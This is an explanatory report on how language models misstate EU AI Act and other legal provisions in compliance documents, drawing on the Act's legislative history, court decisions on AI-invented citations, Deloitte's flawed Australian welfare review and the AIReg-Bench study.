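# How language models misstate binding legal text in regulatory compliance documents

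## Binding legal text and the ways a citation to it goes wrong

A compliance document sets out for regulators, auditors and customers which legal duties apply to an organisation and how it meets them. Companies use language models to draft these documents, and the drafts sometimes get the law wrong. A model may cite an article that no legislature passed, though the best models of 2026 almost never do this in tests. They still quote real articles using wording from a draft of the law or wording that a later act has changed.

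In this report, a citation is wrong if it does not match the binding text, which is the wording of a law that has legal force on a given date, including amendments and corrections. A provision is a numbered unit of that text, such as an article, a section, a paragraph or a point in an annex. The date matters because laws change, sometimes quickly. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) went from proposal to its first major amendment in just over five years.

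### One regulation from proposal to consolidated version

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on it. European Sources Online dates the Council's general approach to 6 December 2022, Parliament's negotiating position to 14 June 2023 and the informal deal between them to 9 December 2023. The negotiations produced official drafts along the way. One of them, the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), has "final" in its title but dates from January 2024, months before the Act was adopted. None of the drafts, including the Commission's proposal, was ever binding, and many of their articles are numbered differently in the law.

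A copy of the "adopted" AI Act saved in March 2024 is a draft, not the law. EU legal experts had not yet translated or validated the text when Parliament voted for it on 13 March, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). In April Parliament published a correction to its position that, as described in DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), fixed language, numbering and cross-references. The Council approved the Act on 21 May, both institutions signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July 2024.

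The authentic text of an EU law is the one published in the Official Journal. Since 1 July 2013, the electronic edition has been the authentic one. The *Official Journal* page on EUR-Lex, the EU's public law database, lists three issues, from 2013, 2014 and 2019, for which the paper copy has legal value instead because the publisher's computer systems had failed.

A regulation becomes part of the law when it enters into force, but people have to follow it only from its date of application, which can be later. A single regulation can have several dates of application. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable for the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after publication. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, but some chapters applied earlier, and the rules for AI in certain regulated products were to apply from August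 2027.

EU institutions correct errors in published laws by issuing a corrigendum. Many corrigenda fix typing errors, but one for the AI Act reversed a definition. The German text of Article 3(40), which defines "biometric categorisation systems", lacked the word *nicht* (not). As printed, the definition covered a system only if the categorising was a side function of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The corrected definition excludes exactly those systems. The Council circulated the correction on 17 September 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2025). DIN Media's catalogue entry, *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), lists a corrigendum dated 9 October, about fifteen months after the law was published.

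English texts also need corrections. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrects the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. It changed an exemption from the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9" to cover those in "paragraphs 2 to 9". Because a notice like this is a short, separate file, people compiling a dataset of legal texts can easily miss it.

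An amendment, unlike a correction, changes the law on purpose. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and a new set of drafts followed. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and replaced them with a different position on 16 June. The Official Journal of the European Union published the final act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the original Act was due to apply.

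The Commission's proposal and the adopted act differ on when the rules for "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's most heavily regulated category, start to apply. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the proposal tied the start to a Commission decision confirming that companies had the means to comply, and set latest dates on which the rules would apply even without a decision. The adopted act drops the decision and makes those latest dates fixed. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

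The same act added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. They came into force on 27 July and apply from 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, wrongly gives the December date as when they "come into force". This error does little harm on a page for the general public, but it would do more in a document that counts a period from the wrong date.

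The AI Act as it stands today consists of the 2024 text, the corrigenda and the 2026 amendment, which EUR-Lex combines in a consolidated version. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation* describes this version as purely a documentation tool with no legal effect; the binding text is in the Official Journal. EUR-Lex explains that the date at the top is the date on which the latest amendment in that version becomes applicable, but one amending act can have several dates of application. A consolidated AI Act dated 27 July 2026 contains prohibitions that did not apply until December, and high-risk duties that will not apply for another year. A consolidated version is a sensible place to start reading, but it does not by itself establish that a given duty applies now.

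### What a reference in a compliance document fixes

Technical documentation under the AI Act is a typical compliance document. The provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must draw it up so that authorities can assess whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out nine points:

1. a general description of the system
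2. its design and development
3. its monitoring and control
4. the suitability of its performance metrics
5. its risk management system
6. changes over its lifecycle
7. the technical standards applied
8. a copy of the declaration of conformity
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale

Several of these points depend on other articles for their content. For instance, Article 9 covers the risk management system and Article 72(3) covers the monitoring plan. Someone working from an old version of Article 72(3) will expect a compulsory template from the Commission, but since July 2026 the law has provided only for guidance with a voluntary template.

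Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation describes what it will do with the data, why this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks to people are and how it will reduce them. Under the amended Article 27(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system may reuse relevant parts of this assessment in a separate fundamental rights assessment, so an error in the first document can end up in the second.

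Each legal reference in a compliance document settles a practical question, such as who must do what. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, used a language model and older text-analysis tools to break the original Act into separate obligations. In their scheme, every obligation has a predicate (the thing to do or achieve) and may also have an addressee who must do it, a target, preconditions and a beneficiary. They counted 729 obligations, but this number is approximate because the step that picks out genuine obligations had a precision of 93% on a sample checked by five experts. At least 136 of the obligations fall on the European Commission rather than on companies, so a compliance document must show whose duty it is citing as well as that the duty exists. Galli and colleagues left time limits out of their scheme because these are hard to extract,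 but the 2026 amendment's biggest changes for companies were to time limits.

The amendment, as the Official Journal of the European Union printed it, shows what a wrong reference can cost:

- **The duty.** Article 4 used to oblige companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, and the article adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A document built on the old wording commits the company to more than the law asks.
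- **The deadline.** A company with a recruitment system that relies on the 2024 timetable will plan for 2 August 2026, sixteen months too early.
- **The authority.** Article 73 sends reports of serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. A new Article 75(1a) sends some of them to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. It covers, with exceptions, high-risk systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model underneath, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A provider in this group that cites only Article 73 will report to the wrong office.

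### The types of error

The table defines the errors and shows which would pass the simplest check, confirming only that the cited number exists. All the examples concern the AI Act as it stands in December 2026.

| Error | Definition | Example | Does it pass a check that the number exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented provision | A cited law, or a numbered part of a real law, that has never existed | "Article 121 of the AI Act" (the last article is 113) | No |
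| Renumbered provision | A provision whose content survives under a different number | Article 10(5) as the basis for using sensitive data to detect bias (now Article 4a) | Only if the check uses the 2024 text or ignores paragraph numbers |
| Draft version | Wording from a text published before adoption | "Under Article 113, a Commission decision can trigger the high-risk rules" | Yes |
| Superseded provision | A provision that a later act has amended, replaced or repealed by the date that matters | "Article 4 obliges companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy" | Yes |
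| Misstated provision | A real provision, correctly numbered, whose wording or effect the document reports wrongly | "Annex IV has thirteen points" (it has nine) | Yes |
| Right article, wrong paragraph | A real article, with a paragraph that contains something else | Article 4(2) for a company's own literacy duty (that is 4(1); 4(2) addresses the Commission and member states) | Yes |

Only an invented provision reliably fails the check, and even then the result depends on which version of the text the reviewer uses. Article 4a did not exist before July 2026, so a reviewer with a 2024 copy of the Act would reject a correct citation to it as an invention. If a model makes up a duty and attaches it to a real provision number, the check does not catch the error. This error counts as a misstated provision because the number is genuine.

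Renumbered, draft and superseded provisions are all wrong versions of real law. Superseded wording was once binding, so it may still be the correct text to cite for a past event, such as one in 2025. Draft wording that did not survive into the final law is never a correct statement of the law.

People can misstate legal text even when the law has not changed and no language model is involved. The thirteen "mandatory contents" come from a vendor's page, Compliance Kit's *Annex IV (Technical Documentation)*. Specialists also make mistakes. Galli and colleagues cite Article 26(7) as a transparency duty of providers, but Article 26 is about deployers, the organisations that use a system.

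### Three routes to a citation

Every question about the law has an as-of date, the date whose law governs the answer. That date is in the past for an incident last spring and in the future for a product launch in 2028. Every language model also has a knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing. Errors arise when the law changes between the cutoff and the as-of date. They can also arise when the training data includes the right version alongside several others.

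A model that answers from memory, without documents or search, cannot check the Official Journal. It produces an article number and a paraphrase because, given its training data, they are likely to follow the question. For the AI Act, that data includes the 2021 proposal, the negotiating texts, the published law and a great deal of commentary on each. A model with a May 2026 cutoff could have learned the dates in the 2024 law, the Commission's proposed replacement and Parliament's March amendments. The Commission's proposal and Parliament's amendments both contained the dates that are now binding, so the model could have learned those dates too, but not that the legislators would adopt them.

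In retrieval over a fixed collection, software finds relevant passages in a stored set of documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The quality of the answer depends heavily on what the collection holds and how the search handles dates. *Hybrid AI to Enhance Legal Drafting with LEOS* (Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for people who draft EU legislation. The tool suggests references to the drafter but writes no text. Given a fragment such as "Regulation 406", it looks for acts with a matching number and year, then for near matches that differ by one character, and ranks the results by subject. It also excludes repealed provisions and picks the version that fits a date the user supplies. However, the collection consists of about 15,000 regulations and directives from 2010 to 2021, so the search cannot return the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024.

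Limiting a collection to official texts in force would not remove every wrong version either. The preamble of the 2026 amending regulation describes the law as it stood before the amendments. Its first recital, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles, gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the AI Act's rules apply. About 40 recitals and 40 amendments later, the regulation postpones some of those rules to August 2028. A search that returns only the first recital gives the model an outdated date from an authentic source.

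A live web search can find text newer than a model's knowledge cutoff, but it returns whatever pages rank well, and few of those are from the Official Journal. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published two marked-up copies of the AI Act, with additions in green and deletions in red. *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows the proposal as of January, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the adopted law as of July. Both are clearly labelled, but a passage taken from the middle of either may appear in the results without its label. DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act* gives the original timetable, with a note that its text is as of 12 July 2024 and that the company retrieved it on 18 June 2026. The timetable was still correct on the day it was retrieved, but it went out of date 39 days later, when the amendment entered into force.

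## Court decisions on AI-made legal errors

Lawyers and people who represent themselves also draft with language models. When judges find errors in these filings, they often describe them in public decisions. Most of these decisions concern invented court cases. They contain much less about legislation and very little about the outdated wording that causes problems in compliance documents.

### What the Charlotin database counts

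Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions on AI-made legal errors in 2025, after noticing how little data there was on the problem. By late November 2026, he had collected 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is easier to get there.

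Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a decision only if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on "hallucinated" material, meaning content that a model made up. An opposing party's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the court never confirmed the alleged AI use, and calls this a judgment call. The database excludes cases in which a judge corrects a wrong citation without mentioning AI.

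Not every entry in the database records a sanction. Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, analysed a copy from 12 October 2026 that held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the US. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and many others end in a warning or an order to explain. The median dollar amount, among the US lawyer entries that give one, is $3,000.

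The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of cases per quarter has since started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

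That explanation is plausible, but the latest quarters are incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November. At most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter decisions, so at least 33 were older ones that Charlotin added late. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, so the autumn figures partly reflect the models people were using in the spring or earlier.

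### Invented cases outnumber errors about legislation

Each entry has labels for the type of error and for what the error concerns. The types include fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresentation and outdated advice. The label "Legal Norm" covers legislation, and "Case Law" covers earlier judgments.

The table counts the labels in 62 of Charlotin's entries, dated 9 to 26 January 2026. An entry counts once under each of its labels, even if the court found several errors of that type. Some entries have more than one label, so the numbers add up to more than 62.

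| Error recorded | Entries (of 62) |
|---|---|
| Invented case law | 59 |
| Misrepresented case law | 19 |
| False quotation from case law | 13 |
| Invented legislation | 2 |
| Misrepresented legislation | 1 |
| Reliance on overturned case law | 2 |
| Reliance on repealed or amended legislation | 0 |

The sample is small, covering less than 3% of the database, and it includes one case twice under slightly different names. Even if the sample were random, finding no repealed or amended legislation in 62 entries would be compatible with a true share of almost 5%, or about 110 cases in the whole database. The US also supplies 52 of the 62 entries. American briefs argue largely from earlier judgments, so they offer more opportunities to invent a case than to misquote a statute, while the opposite is true of compliance documents.

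Two other classifications also lack a category for outdated law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, derived five types of error from US court cases about AI-made citations:

- a case that does not exist
- a case name that does not match its reference
- a wrong page number
- an altered quotation
- a real case that does not support the point

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis is preparing warnings for four types of AI error: a fictional citation, a fictional name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding (what the court decided). Judges evidently don't write much about outdated law when they write about AI, but it could still be common in the filings.

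Some errors about legislation involve laws that do not exist. Charlotin records that in *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner* (November 2025), a lawyer cited the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", which the tribunal found does not exist. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some of these cases included nonexistent statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the findings.

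In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a homelessness case in the English High Court, the claimant's barrister cited five cases that do not exist. Her written argument also treated section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 as requiring the council to house the claimant while it reviewed its decision, but the section says only that the council "may" do so. Checking only that section 188(3) exists would not have caught this error. The judge who first dealt with the errors did not decide whether the barrister had used AI.

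### Invented cases and failed corrections

The first high-profile decision was *Mata v. Avianca*, issued by a federal court in New York in June 2023. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's entry describes at least six decisions in their brief that no court had issued, with quotations and internal citations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

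Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He based the sanctions on their conduct after others had pointed out the mistake, as well as on the mistake itself.

US court rules generally treat a lawyer's signature as a statement that the arguments have a basis in existing law. In *Mata*, Judge Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes this line. A repealed statute is not existing law either, though *Mata* did not involve one.

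Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then loaded its full text and added links to its citations. According to UNC Law Library, both replaced the text with an image within a few days. Until then, someone who searched for *Varghese* could have found the text of the fake opinion in a reputable database.

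In later disputes, lawyers removed the invented cases when an opponent caught them, but kept the arguments. One example is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, from a federal court in Oregon. According to Vaquill, the court ruled in December 2025 that removing the fake cases did not correct the errors, because the legal claims made alongside them remained, and it described this as a coverup. A second order followed in March 2026. The database gives a total of $110,204.38, the highest for any US case involving a lawyer, though its dollar figures can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

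A Delaware decision, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how correcting AI-made errors can fail. In January 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The defendants pointed these out on 27 January. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected version. In it, he kept the wrong statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

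In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge describes a corrected brief that still misstated a real case (Will, 2026). The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision, for the idea that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about someone using company funds for personal benefit.

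The lawyer replied that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. He was right that *Perconti* exists, so a search for the citation would have found it. To find the error, someone had to compare the decision with the sentence in the brief.

People who write compliance documents can make the same mistake. Suppose a company's document quotes Article 4 of the AI Act as requiring a sufficient level of AI literacy, and a reviewer notes that these words are no longer in the law. If someone responded by paraphrasing the quotation, the document would no longer misquote the law, but it would still commit the company to the old duty.

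*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who knew about the risks of AI. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he used. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself, and it contained errors. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It did not sanction the firm, because the firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

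Several courts have linked the size of the penalty to what the lawyer did after someone found the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court ordered the lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the court said that lawyers who discover an error must tell the judges and the other side's lawyers at once and explain where it came from. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor measure of how serious the legal error was or how badly the model performed.

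### Errors from legal research products

Some of these errors came from products made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court said, as quoted by Vaquill, that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The lawyer in *Fletcher* named the research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not establish which source produced the errors.

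A court may be lenient with someone who relied on an established product. A declaration in *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026) cited a Wisconsin criminal case that does not exist, the same kind of error as in *Mata*. The court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a research service. Charlotin notes that it denied sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

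The database is not much use for comparing tools. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so only about a fifth name one. ChatGPT is the most common, in about 57 entries, but it is also very widely used. The ChatGPT label covers both the 2023 version in *Mata* and whatever version a litigant used in 2026, so the database cannot show whether a current model makes an error that an older one made.

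### Why the record gives no error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share of those that someone notices × share of those that a judge writes about*

An error rate is the second item on the right. The database gives only the number on the left, and nobody knows the other three.

**AI-assisted filings.** Few filings say whether the author used AI, so no one knows how many did, but AI use is clearly growing. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (students working there over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings also grew in 2026 while recorded cases fell, something else must have reduced the recorded number. Charlotin's explanation is that models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may also have become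 harder to notice, or judges may have become less inclined to write about them.

The same gap makes it impossible to compare error rates between groups of users. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of its entries under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often. People without lawyers may make more errors per filing, or they may file more AI-written documents.

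Courts evidently miss some citation errors. In *Leiske*, the opponents had both a reason to read the citations closely and the skill to do so, but not every brief is read that way. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (January 2026), the court did not determine whether a brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which identified at least two inventions and several misrepresentations. Liu and colleagues used their own automated checker to find citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use, so a wrong citation alone does not prove that a model wrote it.

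A judge can ignore a bad citation or correct it without mentioning AI, so totals based on court decisions do not include every error. The totals also differ in what they count. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 797 US cases with a warning about bad AI citations on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, while Charlotin had 1,058. Lee's UK collection reached 100 entries in October, but it includes suspected and disputed errors, and its entries are not necessarily separate judgments.

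Lawyers also do not always tell the truth about what caused an error. A US federal prosecutor told a court that the errors in a filing came from a draft he had filed by mistake, when they actually came from an AI platform. According to Brinsa, the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. If nobody had discovered the AI use, there would have been no reason to include the case in a database of AI errors.

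The chance of noticing an error also depends heavily on its type. A search for an invented case usually finds nothing, so a reader needs no knowledge of the subject to become suspicious. A search for an outdated section of a statute succeeds because the section number is correct, and the document's wording may match an official copy exactly. To catch the error, the reader has to work out which date applies, find the version in force on that date and compare it with the document. Automated checkers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that their best system reliably detected nonexistent cases but had more trouble with misdescribed ones.

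This difference alone could make outdated law look rare. Suppose that 100 filings contain an invented case and another 100 rely on a superseded section. If readers notice 50 of the invented cases but only 2 of the superseded sections, and judges write about all of them, the record will show 25 times as many invented cases, even though the two errors are equally common. These numbers are hypothetical, but nothing in the database rules them out.

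Court decisions are even weaker evidence about errors in compliance documents, which cite mostly legislation and usually have no opposing lawyer checking them for mistakes. The decisions show that people file invented citations and misdescribed law, sometimes even after a warning and a correction. To measure how often models make each error, researchers have to give them a known number of questions and check every answer.

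## Errors in compliance and advisory documents outside court

When a compliance report misstates the law, no judge writes a public decision about it, but the details of one faulty report did become public. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a review that contained invented sources, a false court quotation and a reference to nonexistent sections of an Act. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI on the citations, and two government departments later released their correspondence under freedom of information law.

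### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or other obligations. The penalties range from demerit points to cancelled payments, and software makes most of the decisions. Officials found faults in the software that had wrongly affected at least 1,326 people. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the framework followed social security law and policy.

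Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) reports that only 83 of the 368 system rules tested had a clear basis in law or policy and worked as specified. The report is an outside review with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice, so it is not a typical compliance document, but it similarly compares a system with the legal duties that apply to it.

Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and the full report on 4 July. The table lists the main errors, drawn from two press enquiries and a line-by-line check by staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, all in the department's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025).

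| What Deloitte cited | What was wrong | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford | Neither exists | Journalist, 22 August |
| An article by Carolyn Adams | It does not exist | Journalist, 22 August |
| An article by Terry Carney | The article is real but the title is wrong | Journalist, 22 August |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court order in *Amato v Commonwealth* | The order has neither the quotation nor those paragraphs | Journalist, 27 August |
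| A reference number for *Amato* | It belongs to an unrelated migration case | Journalist, 27 August |
| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 | The Act has no such sections | Department staff |
| The Commonwealth Risk Management Policy, dated July 2014 | The government had updated it in November 2022 | Department staff |

*Amato* is a 2019 case about Robodebt, an automated scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged tax data. The false quotation put the burden on the decision-maker to be satisfied, on the evidence, that someone owes a debt. Justice Davies made a similar finding, that the decision-maker had no material capable of supporting the conclusion that a debt existed. Someone who knew the case could therefore easily have read the quotation without suspicion. The missing paragraph numbers would have shown that it was false, but only to a reader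 who opened the order.

Deloitte cited sections 42UC to 42UO as the framework's legal basis, but the corrected report cites sections 42AC to 42Z. The wrong range also appears in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), one page after a footnote that correctly cites Part 3, Division 3AA of the same Act. Sections 42UC to 42UO are invented unless an earlier version of the Act contained them. Neither press enquiry mentioned these sections.

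The risk policy is a real document, but the version cited is out of date. Although it is government policy rather than legislation, this is the same mistake as citing a superseded section of a law.

### How the errors got past two reviews

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Near the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used them to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they supplied the full source list, the drafts and a style guide. Deloitte wrote that its review of MyAssist's output had corrected some errors but missed others. It did not separately attribute the wrong section numbers or the outdated policy to AI.

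Deloitte called both jobs "publishing related tasks". People who would not ask a chatbot which law applies may still let one tidy their footnotes, and a model completing a citation may make up a plausible title or number. The models in MyAssist were old by 2026 standards, so the case is better evidence of how reviewers miss errors than of how often current models make them.

The department also looked at the footnotes before publication. Under the schedule, the department had until 2 July to comment. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte twelve "initial formatting issues". Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers, and testing links cannot expose an invented book that has no link.

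Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors because he recognised the name of Crawford, a professor at the same university. According to Fortune (2025), he read a passage that credited her with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. Readers had no similar clue that the section numbers were false. Rudge alerted the media, and the *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report.

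Department staff then went through the footnotes and found errors that the journalist had not raised. Their check was inconsistent. In several footnotes they noted that an Ombudsman's report on Robodebt was number 2, not number 3, but they marked the same wrong number as accurate in two others. Deloitte had also attributed one of Carney's articles to two different journals, and staff marked both citations as accurate. In each case the source was real, and the staff may have stopped checking once they found it.

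### The corrections and the refund

Deloitte first responded on 22 August, saying the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the court quotation, which Deloitte had used in its summary of the case.

Deloitte's first list of corrections replaced six citations to one of the invented books with citations to a single real chapter. The invented citations had given exact pages, such as 47–9 and 122–5, but the replacements gave none. The citation to the other invented book did not record where the claim came from, so the intended source had to be guessed. Deloitte substituted *Interpreting Executive Power*, while department staff thought the intended book was *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

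Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September, and the department published the new report on 3 October. Karp reported in the *Australian Financial Review* that the new report contained new citation errors. Two academics whose work was cited questioned whether the citations were relevant, which raised the concern that Deloitte had replaced nonexistent sources with real ones that had little bearing on welfare compliance. The lawyer in *Leiske* had also kept his argument after losing the support for it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which does not list the changes.

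Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) knew the cause of the errors. DEWR denied this in a letter of 8 September, included in its *Documents released under FOI* (2025). DEWR wrote that it had agreed to an AI tool for analysing software code, but that nobody had told it AI had caused the citation errors. The corrected report discloses the code tool, but Deloitte's list of changes does not mention any disclosure of the tools it used on the citations.

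In the same letter, the department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because of the errors and because Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The Greens (2025), whose senators questioned officials about the case, reported that the Finance Department confirmed the A$97,587 refund at a Senate hearing. The refund is about 22% of the A$440,000 fee given in Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

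Deloitte has maintained that the corrections do not affect its findings. That is plausible for its findings about the software, which rest mainly on tests of the code, internal documents and interviews. The same defence would be much weaker for a typical compliance document, because its findings are often claims about the cited text itself, namely that a named section applies and that the company meets it in a stated way.

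A second Deloitte report, a health report for a Canadian provincial government, is weaker evidence. Its disputed citations are to research rather than law, and *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes its errors as potentially AI-generated.

### AIReg-Bench tests judgments, not citations

Researchers have almost no real AI Act files in which to study errors. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *AIReg-Bench* that little or no technical documentation of real systems is public, perhaps because companies treat it as confidential or legally privileged. They therefore had a model write documentation to test how well other models judge whether a system complies with the Act.

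The model, GPT-4.1 mini, worked in three steps:

1. It described fictional AI systems in eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring.
2. It received one description and one of five articles of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15), and planned whether and how the system would breach that article.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to fit the plan.

This produced 120 excerpts. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

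Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three raters per excerpt. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and used a similar scale for the excerpt's plausibility as a real company's documentation. The median plausibility score was 4. A small, cheap model can evidently write documentation that looks plausible to legally trained readers, so a professional appearance is poor evidence that the content is correct.

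The experts agreed only moderately on compliance, with agreement of 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

Ten models then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the experts' median. They used weighted kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It counts a gap of two points four times as much as a gap of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, did best with 0.863 and scored within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst with 0.624. It was also lenient, scoring above the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and below them on only 1.7%. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts.

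AIReg-Bench measures compliance judgments, not citation accuracy. The researchers gave every model the text of the relevant article, so no model had to find the right provision or recall its wording. A model could score well on the benchmark and still cite the wrong article when answering from memory.

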